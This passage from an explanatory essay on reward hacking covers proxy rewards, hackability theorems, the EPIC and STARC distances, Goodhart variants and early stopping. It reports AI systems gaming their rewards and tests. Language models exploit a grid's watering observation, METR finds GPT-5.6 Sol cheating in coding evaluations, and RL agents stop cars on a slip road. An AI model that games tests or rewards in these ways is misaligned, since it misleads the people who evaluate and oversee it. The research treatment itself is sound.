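| Model | Observed reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
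| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The models rank in exactly opposite orders on observed reward and hidden performance. We shouldn't make too much of the first three models' order on hidden performance, because their scores are close together and the standard deviations are around 0.2. Qwen3-235B-Instruct is more clearly ahead on hidden performance, although it comes last on observed reward.

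Its observed reward and hidden performance are identical, and errors can't have cancelled out to produce this match. The bucket can make a dry tomato look watered but never the reverse, so the observed reward is never too low. An average error of zero therefore means that the error was always zero. The observed reward measured this model's performance accurately, but the reward was low, since the best achievable hidden performance is about 15.

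The other three models' behavior is harder to interpret. Çağatan and Zhao gave them the grid and the available actions but didn't mention the goal or the reward, so a model could end up in the bucket cell without trying to gain anything from it. They describe the gaps as consistent with exploiting the observation, and the results don't support a much stronger claim. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct its goal in a separate test on a boat-race grid, its hidden performance rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so at least some of its original failure on that grid came from not knowing the task.

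Learning the reward from examples does not guarantee a better one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports an experiment on a tomato grid where the true reward counts each plant only on the agent's first visit, when the agent waters it. The learning method received 1,800 preferences between pairs of runs. In many of these pairs, the better run visited more tomato cells, and the reward model learned to reward the agent whenever it entered one. The learned reward fitted those comparisons well because the runs that visited more tomato cells also watered more plants, but the resulting policy stayed in a single tomato cell.

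### When a test score depends on the treatment of cheating

The same problem can affect tests of what an AI model can do. In June 2026 METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

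METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. By cheating it means exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods that a task doesn't allow, instead of solving the task as intended. The result then depended mostly on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
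|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, although they all describe the same model.

A time horizon is the result of a capability test, and nobody used it here as a training reward. The error identity still applies to the scores that go into it. During the test, the model is a fixed policy, and its success rate on a task is its average points per attempt. Changing the points for cheating from 0 to 1 raises that average by exactly the share of attempts in which the model cheated. If it never cheated, the change would have no effect, just as the reward assigned to a false scan has no effect on P0.

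The figures can spread so far apart because the time horizon is an estimate of the task length at which the model fails half the time, not an average. The tasks only go up to about a day, so if the model seems to succeed at most of the long ones, the estimate has to be extrapolated well beyond the data. METR says that 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably.

None of the three rules shows what the model could have done without cheating. The lowest figure may be too low, because METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and some of them might have succeeded legitimately. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do in the intended way. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which made the confidence interval very wide.

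METR's own test was not enough to judge the model's abilities, so it also used other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

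## When do a proxy and the true reward rank policies alike?

A proxy is safe for choosing between policies as long as it never puts two of them in the wrong order, even if it gets their values wrong. The delivery robot's shaped reward was off by 50 for every policy, but the best policy still scored highest.

### Hackable and unhackable pairs

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. Write V₁(π) and V₂(π) for the values of policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

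V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′)

Two reward functions are unhackable on a set of policies if they never rank two of those policies in opposite orders. The scanner proxy and the true reward are hackable because they rank P0 and P1 in opposite orders.

The definition doesn't mention training because Skalse and colleagues wanted to avoid guessing which policies a training algorithm will pass through, since training sometimes improves a policy suddenly. If the proxy puts no pair of policies in the wrong order, any change that raises a policy's proxy value won't lower its true value.

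Ties don't count as disagreements, so a proxy may give two policies the same value when one is truly better. Two kinds of unhackable pair are uninteresting. The reward functions may be equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order. Or one of them may be trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, so it can't contradict the other's ranking but is no help in choosing a policy. Because a trivial reward is unhackable with every other reward, unhackability is not transitive. A proxy and the true reward can each be unhackable with a second, trivial proxy and still be hackable with each other.

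*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies this definition to language models, where a policy's value is the average reward of its responses to prompts drawn from some distribution.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The central theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random. If two reward functions are unhackable on this set, then they are equivalent or at least one of them is trivial. The paper's abstract mentions only the second case, that one of the two functions must be constant.

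The robot's triangle of occupancies shows why. Value is linear in occupancy, so the points with any given true value lie on a straight line, and the lines for different values are parallel. The proxy has its own set of parallel lines. Each point inside the triangle lies on one true line and one proxy line. If the two lines cross, they divide the area around the point into four wedges. Both values are higher than at the point in one wedge, and both are lower in the opposite one. In each of the other two, one value is higher and the other lower, so the proxy and the true reward disagree about whether a nearby policy there is better than the policy at the point.

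The two reward functions can avoid being hackable only if their lines coincide. A step across the shared line then either raises both values, in which case the reward functions are equivalent, or raises one and lowers the other, in which case they are hackable. A trivial reward has no lines because its value is the same everywhere.

With more states and actions, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts, but the argument is the same. It requires only a small open set of policies, meaning one where each policy can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Because the planes are flat and parallel across the whole space, if the proxy and the true reward rank policies alike within that set, they rank them alike everywhere.

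Suppose the company corrects its scanner proxy so that a false scan earns −0.9, close to the true −1. Always delivering hastily has a value of 5 under both rewards. A policy that delivers carefully 74 percent of the time and scans falsely the other 26 percent has a proxy value of 5.06 and a true value of 4.8. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the corrected proxy is still hackable. If the proxy gives 1 for a careful delivery and 0.5 for a hasty one, −1 is the only reward for a false scan that makes it unhackable.

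Such pairs also occur among good policies. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best value, however small the margin. They also prove it for nearly deterministic policies, such as those that give some action at least 99 percent probability in every state. The result holds because both sets still contain an open patch. For the robot, delivering hastily 10 percent of the time and carefully otherwise has a value of 9.5 under both rewards. Replacing the hasty deliveries with 2.6 percent false scans gives 9.506 under the corrected proxy and 9.48 under the true reward.

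*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem differently, by considering how a small change to the policy affects the two values. If some change raises one value and lowers the other, the pair is hackable. If no change does, the two orderings are the same. The argument doesn't need value to be linear in whichever component is wrong, so it also works for an imperfect simulator with a correct reward function. Unless the simulator orders all policies correctly or gives them all the same value, it reverses the true order of at least one pair of policies.

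The theorem applies less directly to language models. A network with billions of weights cannot represent every possible distribution over 10⁴⁷ replies, so the policies it can reach fill no volume in the full space. This offers little reassurance, because Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite policy sets without volume where an interesting unhackable pair exists and others where a candidate pair fails.

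### Finite sets of policies

But if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite problem, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues prove this by gradually turning the true reward into its negative, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. Every ranking of one policy above another must eventually reverse, passing through a tie first. Stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that no longer distinguishes some policies but reverses no ranking.

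*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the condition, missing from the original theorem, that the policies' occupancies must not all lie on one line. With just two policies of different true value, a proxy must order them correctly, tie them or reverse them, which makes it equivalent, trivial or hackable, respectively.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves a result about a set that contains only an existing reference policy and the policy optimised for the learned reward. On this set, "unhackable" means only that the proxy and the true reward do not rank the two policies in opposite orders, which is a much weaker guarantee than unhackability over all policies.

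The most natural unhackable proxies are simplifications. A simplification may turn a strict ranking into a tie, but it keeps all existing ties and never reverses a ranking. The three deterministic policies of the delivery robot have true values of 10, 5 and −10. A proxy with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 gives them values of 10, 5 and 5, so it simplifies the true reward by treating a hasty delivery and a false scan as equal. Choosing among the three policies by this proxy is safe because the highest-valued policy is still to always deliver carefully.

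The proxy stops being safe once the robot can randomise. A policy that delivers carefully 10 percent of the time and scans falsely otherwise has a proxy value of 5.5, higher than the 5 for hasty delivery, but its true value is −8.

Even in a finite set of policies, there may be little room to simplify a reward. Skalse and colleagues examine a problem with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Any reward function that gives three of them the same value must also give it to the fourth, because their occupancies are the corners of a four-sided figure in a plane, and a linear function that is equal at three of those corners is constant. So a reward that ties two of the policies can't be simplified further. If all the values differ, a simplification exists, provided the occupancies don't lie on one line.

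### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues' main example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its total reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. For now, it either cleans each room or doesn't, which gives eight possible policies.

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Result | A pair in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable | None |
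| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable | Attic alone against bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable | Attic and bedroom against kitchen alone |

The first proxy leaves out the kitchen, so it ranks one set of rooms above another only if the first set contains at least one more of the other two rooms. The kitchen is worth 1, so including it in the second set can at most make the two sets equal in true reward. The second proxy counts only the attic, although the other two rooms together are worth more. In the last two rows, the proxy ignores differences in importance, which is harmless unless the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms combined.

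The first proxy is unhackable but isn't a simplification, because it gives different values to cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen, which are equally good under the true reward. The third proxy is a simplification. The eight true values are all different, so it has no ties to break.

Skalse and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that a proxy can leave out details if all of them together matter less than any single detail it keeps. They also say that this rule is hard to turn into a general method, and that it seems necessary to check every pair of sets of rooms.

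The rule also depends on the robot cleaning whole rooms. It can fail even for the first proxy, the safe one, if the robot cleans each room with some probability. Suppose policy A cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and nothing else, while policy B cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives A 0.6 and B 0.5, but the true values are 0.6 and 1.5. When the robot cleaned whole rooms, any advantage under the proxy was at least 1, enough to offset the kitchen's value of 1, which the proxy omits. With probabilities, the advantage can be too small to do so.

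### Is the condition too strict?

If a false-scan reward of −0.9 instead of −1 is enough to make a proxy hackable, the label seems to be of little use for identifying dangerous proxies. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "strict, arguably too strict". A proxy is hackable if hacking is merely possible, and when they wrote in 2022, developers had usually managed to avoid hacking with some care.

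Their main worry about the definition is that it treats both kinds of disagreement alike. A policy with a high proxy value and a low true value is dangerous because training may produce it, but a policy with a low proxy value and a high true value usually isn't, because training on the proxy will probably never produce it. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They make an exception for simple policies of the second kind. If training produces one early on, people may come to trust the proxy before further training makes things worse.

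They suggest two ways to relax the definition. One counts a misordered pair only if the true values differ by more than a tolerance ε. The other counts how many pairs are misordered, which requires an assumption about how likely training is to reach each policy.

With the tolerance ε set at 0.3, the delivery robot's corrected proxy passes and the original scanner proxy fails. Under the corrected proxy, a policy change that raises the proxy value can lower the true value by at most about 0.26, which is 1.3 percent of the range from −10 to 10. Under the original proxy, switching from careful delivery to false scanning raises the proxy value but lowers the true value by 20, the full range.

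*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a similar tolerance for simulators and gets a positive result. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and the simulator's next-state probabilities are off by at most 0.001 in total variation distance (the largest error in the probability of any set of next states). Then one policy can't be better than another by more than about 0.1 in the simulator and worse by more than about 0.1 in the real environment, where values can be as high as 10. With γ at 0.99, the same bound allows reversals of up to about 10 on each side, with values as high as 100.

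What does follow from the strict theorem, I would not put more strongly than Skalse and colleagues do.

They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking that policy before anyone deploys it.

### EPIC: comparing the rewards themselves

Measuring how far apart two reward functions are is more useful than asking only whether they rank policies alike. Subtracting one from the other is a poor measure, because shaping and rescaling can make the difference huge without changing the order of any policies.

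Another common way to evaluate a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method. They object that training takes a lot of compute, and that a bad policy may come from a failure of the training algorithm even when the reward is fine. A good policy can also result from a reward that is wrong about outcomes the policy avoids.

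Two reward functions on a 3 × 3 grid illustrate the last point. When every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy, so someone using the rollout method could conclude that they are equivalent. When the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes it worth giving up some reward to take a detour away from a "cliff" with a reward of −4.

Their alternative is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which compares two reward functions without training anything. The first step removes shaping by replacing each reward with

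C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random from distributions that the evaluator chooses, and E is the average over those draws. Suppose a designer adds 5 to the potential of s. Shaping then lowers both R(s,a,s′) and the average of R(s,A,S′) by 5. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The term with s′ cancels the effect of the next state's potential in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

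The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, over a coverage distribution that specifies how much each transition counts. Correlation ignores positive changes of scale. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for none and 1 for a perfect negative one.

The delivery robot has only one state, so the first step just subtracts the average reward, which doesn't affect the correlation. The distance between the scanner proxy and the true reward then depends entirely on the coverage:

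| Coverage | Careful | Hasty | False scan | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.84 | 0.96 |

Under P0 the two rewards look identical. Giving false scans a weight of 1 percent cuts the correlation by more than half. The corrected proxy, which gives −0.9 for a false scan, has a distance of only 0.007 under equal weights, but it is also hackable.

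Even with P0 as the coverage, the correlation is more informative than P0's value. The sign-reversed reward function also gave P0 a value of 8, but its correlation with the true reward under P0 is −1. The two measures differ because the correlation uses the reward for each delivery, while the value is only the sum of those rewards.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four reward functions by different methods and designed a fifth, called Mirage, to fool the distance measures. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way state, where it pays more than the goal does. They computed each distance with coverage from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward function, both in the original maze and in one with the wall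 in a different place, and measured the true return:

| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inverse RL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
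| Inverse RL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance went with a good return in both mazes, and the choice of coverage made little difference. The choice matters much more for Mirage. The expert never goes near the mirage, so under expert coverage Mirage looks perfect, even though it is the second-worst reward function. The random policy seldom gets there either, but the mixture does, because its expert part gets it around the wall and its random part then makes it wander. In this case the rollout method would have done better than EPIC with poor coverage, since a policy trained on Mirage fails visibly.

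The two inverse reinforcement learning methods train a policy and a reward function together. The policies trained this way did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the original policies took but poor on those a new policy encounters while learning.

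### What EPIC guarantees

Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on regret. If someone trains an optimal policy on the proxy, its regret is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true rewards, and K describes the coverage. K has to be large enough that K times the coverage of each transition is at least the probability with which either optimal policy, the proxy's or the true one, makes that transition at any given time. The bound holds for environments nobody has tested, as long as the coverage includes the transitions that matter there.

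With P0 as the coverage, no K works for the scanner proxy, because P0 gives false scans a weight of 0 and the proxy's optimal policy gives them a weight of 1. The distance of 0 therefore comes with no guarantee, which is correct because the regret is 20. Under equal weights K is 3, but the bound then allows a regret of several hundred, although the largest possible regret is 20. The bound is informative only for proxies that are very close to the true reward.

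*STARC*, a later paper that Gleave co-wrote, criticises the bound for a different reason. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues argue that a loss matters relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, whereas EPIC's bound scales with the size of the rewards. Shaping the robot's true reward with a potential of 50 makes ‖R‖₂, and therefore the bound, more than five times as large, although the gap between the best and worst policies stays the same. They prove that EPIC gives no upper bound on regret measured relative to that gap. They also show that it gives no lower bound, since two reward functions can be some distance apart under EPIC and still order all policies identically in every environment.

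### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

Their own family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison or STARC, works in three steps. The first is to canonicalise, which means replacing each reward function with a standard version that is the same for all functions differing only by shaping or S′-redistribution. One way to do this uses the value function of a fixed policy π:

c(R)(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S′) − Vπ(s) + γVπ(S′)]

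The first step produces the advantage function of a fixed policy π. Any policy can serve as π, but it must be the same for both reward functions, and each reward function must be adjusted using its own value function. The second step divides each advantage function by its size to remove differences of scale. The third measures the distance between the two normalised functions.

If π picks each of the robot's actions with equal probability, the steps look like this:

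| Action | True advantage | Proxy advantage | True, normalised | Proxy, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful delivery | 0.83 | −0.17 | 0.57 | −0.15 |
| Hasty delivery | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.23 | −0.62 |
| False delivery scan | −1.17 | 0.83 | −0.79 | 0.77 |

The straight-line distance between the last two columns is 1.92, out of a maximum of 2. For the corrected proxy, the distance is 0.014. In a problem with one state, this distance is exactly twice the EPIC distance under equal weights. Policy evaluation supplies only the baseline to subtract, so the comparison still needs the reward of every action.

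Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that every STARC distance gives an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss from switching to a policy that the proxy ranks at least as high as the old one. The loss is the drop in true value as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. No such switch loses more than a constant times the distance, and some such switch loses at least another constant times the distance. The constants depend on the environment but not on the reward functions. For the robot, the worst switch loses 1.3 percent under the corrected proxy, which is at a distance of 0.014, and 100 percent under the scanner proxy, which is at a distance of 1.92. A distance of zero means that the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically.

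STARC uses the same geometry as the theorem on hackability. The theorem concerns whether the two reward functions' lines of equal value coincide, and STARC in effect measures the angle at which they cross. Even a tiny angle makes a proxy hackable, but the wedges where the two reward functions disagree are then so narrow that a policy can't lose much inside them.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues generated small random environments and 49,152 pairs of reward functions, then measured how well each distance correlated with the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for STARC with the fixed-policy method above. Measuring size and distance in other ways changed the results a great deal, and one variant that kept EPIC's first step had a correlation of only 0.052.

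The estimates are less reliable when an evaluator has to sample. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, a shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was about 0.90. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for a negative version of the true reward. The order was right, so the method could still rank candidate proxies, but an evaluator could not have told from the 0.90 that the shaped copy was a perfect proxy.

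### What the distances require

Coverage is also a practical problem. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) give the example of a 10 × 10 grid. It has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between squares, but an agent that can only move to neighbouring squares makes fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's first step averages over rewards that such an agent never samples, and their absence distorts the result. Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a variant with extra averaging terms that is less distorted by gaps. They also object to STARC's use of value functions, because computing these can take about as much computation as the policy training that direct comparison was supposed to avoid.

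EPIC does not use the transition probabilities, so an evaluator can use it before knowing which environment the policy will run in. STARC requires at least samples from that environment, and its stronger guarantees apply only there.

Both need the true reward, or something very close to it. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that it is rarely available outside benchmarks. Without it, they suggest comparing reward models from different methods or data and looking for clusters, because several methods are more likely to agree on a correct answer. Agreement is weak evidence if the models share a blind spot. Ten models trained on P0's scanner logs could agree closely about deliveries and all be unreliable on false scans.

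They also propose querying the true reward a limited number of times, perhaps by asking experts, and fitting a stand-in that can be reused. EPIC distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward, a proxy's distance from the true reward is at most 0.1 more than its distance from the stand-in. Unhackability gives no similar guarantee because it is not transitive. Someone still has to establish the 0.1 bound, which for the delivery robot means working out what a false scan is worth.

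## Why does agreement break down when the proxy is optimised?

A proxy can mislead a company that never trains a policy, if the company evaluates enough policies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

Suppose a company collects delivery policies from many suppliers, and their true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each policy's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error, also normal with mean 0 and variance 1. For a policy picked in advance, the score is right on average. But a policy picked because it scored 4 has an expected true value of only 2. True values of 4 are so rare that a true value of 2 with an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely as a true value of 4 with no error.

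Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general formula. When both means are zero, it reads:

expected true value = proxy score × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

The best of 250 such policies would score about 4. The company ends up with a policy worth 2, believes it is worth 4, and passes over another worth about 2.8.

The winning policy's score will fall on fresh runs if part of it was luck, but not if the error lies in the reward function. Decision analysts call this kind of disappointment the optimizer's curse, and *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) calls its combination with Goodhart's law "Goodhart's curse".

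*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, by using Bayes' theorem to correct the scores. Here the correction halves every score, which doesn't change which policy comes first. But if some scores are more reliable than others, the correction can change the order. A score of 3 with an error variance of 0.25 implies an expected true value of 2.4, which beats the 2 implied by the score of 4. To make the correction, the company has to know the variances, which it can't learn from proxy scores alone.

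With normal errors, a higher score still means a higher expected true value, so selecting for score does no harm, even though the chosen policy's true value tends to fall short of its score. But suppose the error is 0 for 99 policies in 100 and 10 for the rest, because they happen to trigger a bug. A policy that scores 3 almost certainly has a true value of 3, but one that scores 10 almost certainly triggers the bug, and its expected true value is 0, no better than that of a policy picked at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful.

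### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. One is selection on a noisy score, which they call regressional Goodhart and regard as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the observed relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit.

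Causal Goodhart occurs when intervening on the proxy breaks its relationship with the true reward. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by changing them directly, without teaching the students anything.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure to pursue its own goals. In one story, which may not be true, the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money.

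The mechanisms often occur together. The scanner proxy is mainly a case of extremal Goodhart, because it is wrong only on false scans, which P0 never makes. Bayes' theorem would not help much here, because the company could estimate the usual size of the proxy's errors from P0's deliveries, but the estimate would be zero.

### The turn at the boundary

These categories don't explain why the true value often rises for a while before it falls. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues give a geometric explanation for reinforcement learning in finite problems. They consider steepest ascent, which changes the policy's occupancies in whichever direction raises the proxy value fastest. They expect most training algorithms to roughly follow such a path.

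Suppose the delivery company's new proxy penalises false scans but overvalues speed. It gives 0.5 for a careful delivery, 1 for a hasty one and −1 for a false scan, while the true rewards are still 1, 0.5 and −1. Training starts with all three actions equally likely, which is the middle of the triangle of occupancies.

| Point on the path | Careful | Hasty | False scan | Proxy value | True value |
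|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Edge of the triangle | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0 | 7.86 | 7.14 |
| Corner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

On the first stretch of the path, the robot replaces false scans with both kinds of delivery, which raises the proxy value and the true value. When the probability of a false scan reaches zero, the path hits the edge of the triangle and has to turn. From there, the proxy value can rise only if the robot replaces careful deliveries with hasty ones, and this lowers the true value from 7.14 to 5.

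The proxy and its errors stay the same throughout optimisation. The proxy scored careful and hasty deliveries wrongly from the start, but the gain from giving up false scans was so large that the mistake hardly showed.

Karwowski and colleagues measure the disagreement between two reward functions by the angle between them, after removing the part of each reward that no policy can affect. This angle is one of the STARC distances. If it is less than 90 degrees and training starts in the interior, the true value always rises at first. The angle is 28 degrees for the speed proxy. For the original scanner proxy it is 147 degrees, and the true value falls from the first step.

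In larger problems the polytope has many faces, and the path turns each time it hits a new one. Not every turn is harmful, but each one widens the angle between the path and the direction in which the proxy increases fastest. As this angle widens, the proxy gains less per unit of distance and the true value has more room to fall, so later turns are riskier than earlier ones.

### Stopping early

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose we know that the proxy is at most an angle θ away from the true reward. Training should stop before the first stretch on which

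proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × size of the proxy

Distance here means the straight-line distance between occupancies, and the proxy's size is the length of its reward vector after the same adjustment as for the angle. When the path makes an angle φ with the proxy, the proxy value rises by the proxy's size times cos φ per unit of distance. A true reward at an angle θ to the proxy could make an angle of up to φ + θ with the path. If φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ is less than sin θ, moving along the path may lower the true value.

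For the speed proxy, the threshold is 0.69 when gains are measured in average reward. The gain per unit of distance is 1.47 on the way to the edge, which is above the threshold, and 0.35 along the edge, which is below it. Training therefore stops at the edge, where the true value is 7.14.

Now suppose the company was right about speed, and hasty deliveries really are worth more. With the same angle of 28 degrees, the rule stops optimisation at the same point, and the robot gets a true value of 7.86 out of a possible 10. The rule guards against every reward function within the angle, so it gives up gains that most of them would have allowed.

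Karwowski and colleagues found that this stopping rule prevented every drop in true value in their experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of environment. They recommend the rule where avoiding a drop is essential. They also derive a training objective that maximises the worst true value over all reward functions within the angle, without following any particular path.

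Both methods need an upper bound on the angle. If the real angle is larger than the bound, the policy may do as badly as it would have if training had continued. The angle could be estimated from expert judgements of the true reward, but not from P0's scanner log.

### How often does the true value fall?

To measure how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues rescaled each reward function so that the worst policy had a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. They then trained policies on a proxy with increasing optimisation pressure, for example by gradually reducing a bonus for random behaviour. The "normalised drop height" is the highest true value at any pressure minus the true value at full pressure. On the path above, the speed proxy has a drop of about 0.11.

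The environments were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff, random problems with up to 512 states, and trees. In each one the researchers drew two random reward functions, treated one as true, and blended it with the other in steps to make ten proxies at different distances from the true reward. This gave 30,400 data points. The true value dropped in 19.3 percent of the experiments, and the drops were less severe for short-sighted agents.

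That figure is weak evidence of how often a real designer's reward would fail, because designers don't write random functions and the count includes drops of any size. The other 80.7 percent are not all successes either, since the true value can level off far below the best achievable without ever falling. The experiments do show that drops are common even when nobody builds a trap into the environment, and that they become rarer as the proxy gets closer to the true reward.

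### More capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether a better learner does at least as well as a weaker one when both optimise a proxy. They used nine proxies in four simulated environments: motorway traffic with some self-driving cars, restrictions during a COVID outbreak, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one consideration with another, and some measured a consideration in only part of the environment.

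They trained policies on each proxy using neural networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, then measured the true reward.

| Environment | What is wrong with the proxy | Does true reward fall? | Is the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
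| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives health costs too little weight | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine settings, and in four of those five it fell suddenly. Pan and colleagues call these sudden drops phase transitions because the policies on either side of each drop behave in visibly different ways.

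In the clearest case, self-driving cars have to merge onto a busy motorway. The true reward depends on commute times and the proxy on average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones learned to stop the self-driving cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because most of the cars were on the motorway, but the passengers in the stopped cars couldn't complete their commutes.

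An evaluation of one of the small policies could not have revealed this flaw in the proxy, because the small policies didn't park.

Whether some of the other cases count as failures depends more on what one accepts as the true goal. In the insulin simulation, the larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. They count as failures because they used more insulin, and the true reward is the expected cost to a patient who can't easily afford it. In the COVID simulation, the larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The true reward falls because it includes the political damage from restricting people before they can see a reason for it.

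Pan and colleagues also varied capability in ways other than network size. In the traffic simulation, giving the agent finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More testing in the COVID simulation, which gave the agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect. In Riverraid, where larger networks did no harm, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The count of five therefore applies to network size, and a different measure of capability could give a different count.

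Capability was harmless when the proxy rewarded the right behaviour. In Riverraid with the shooting penalty, the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could stay alive without shooting.

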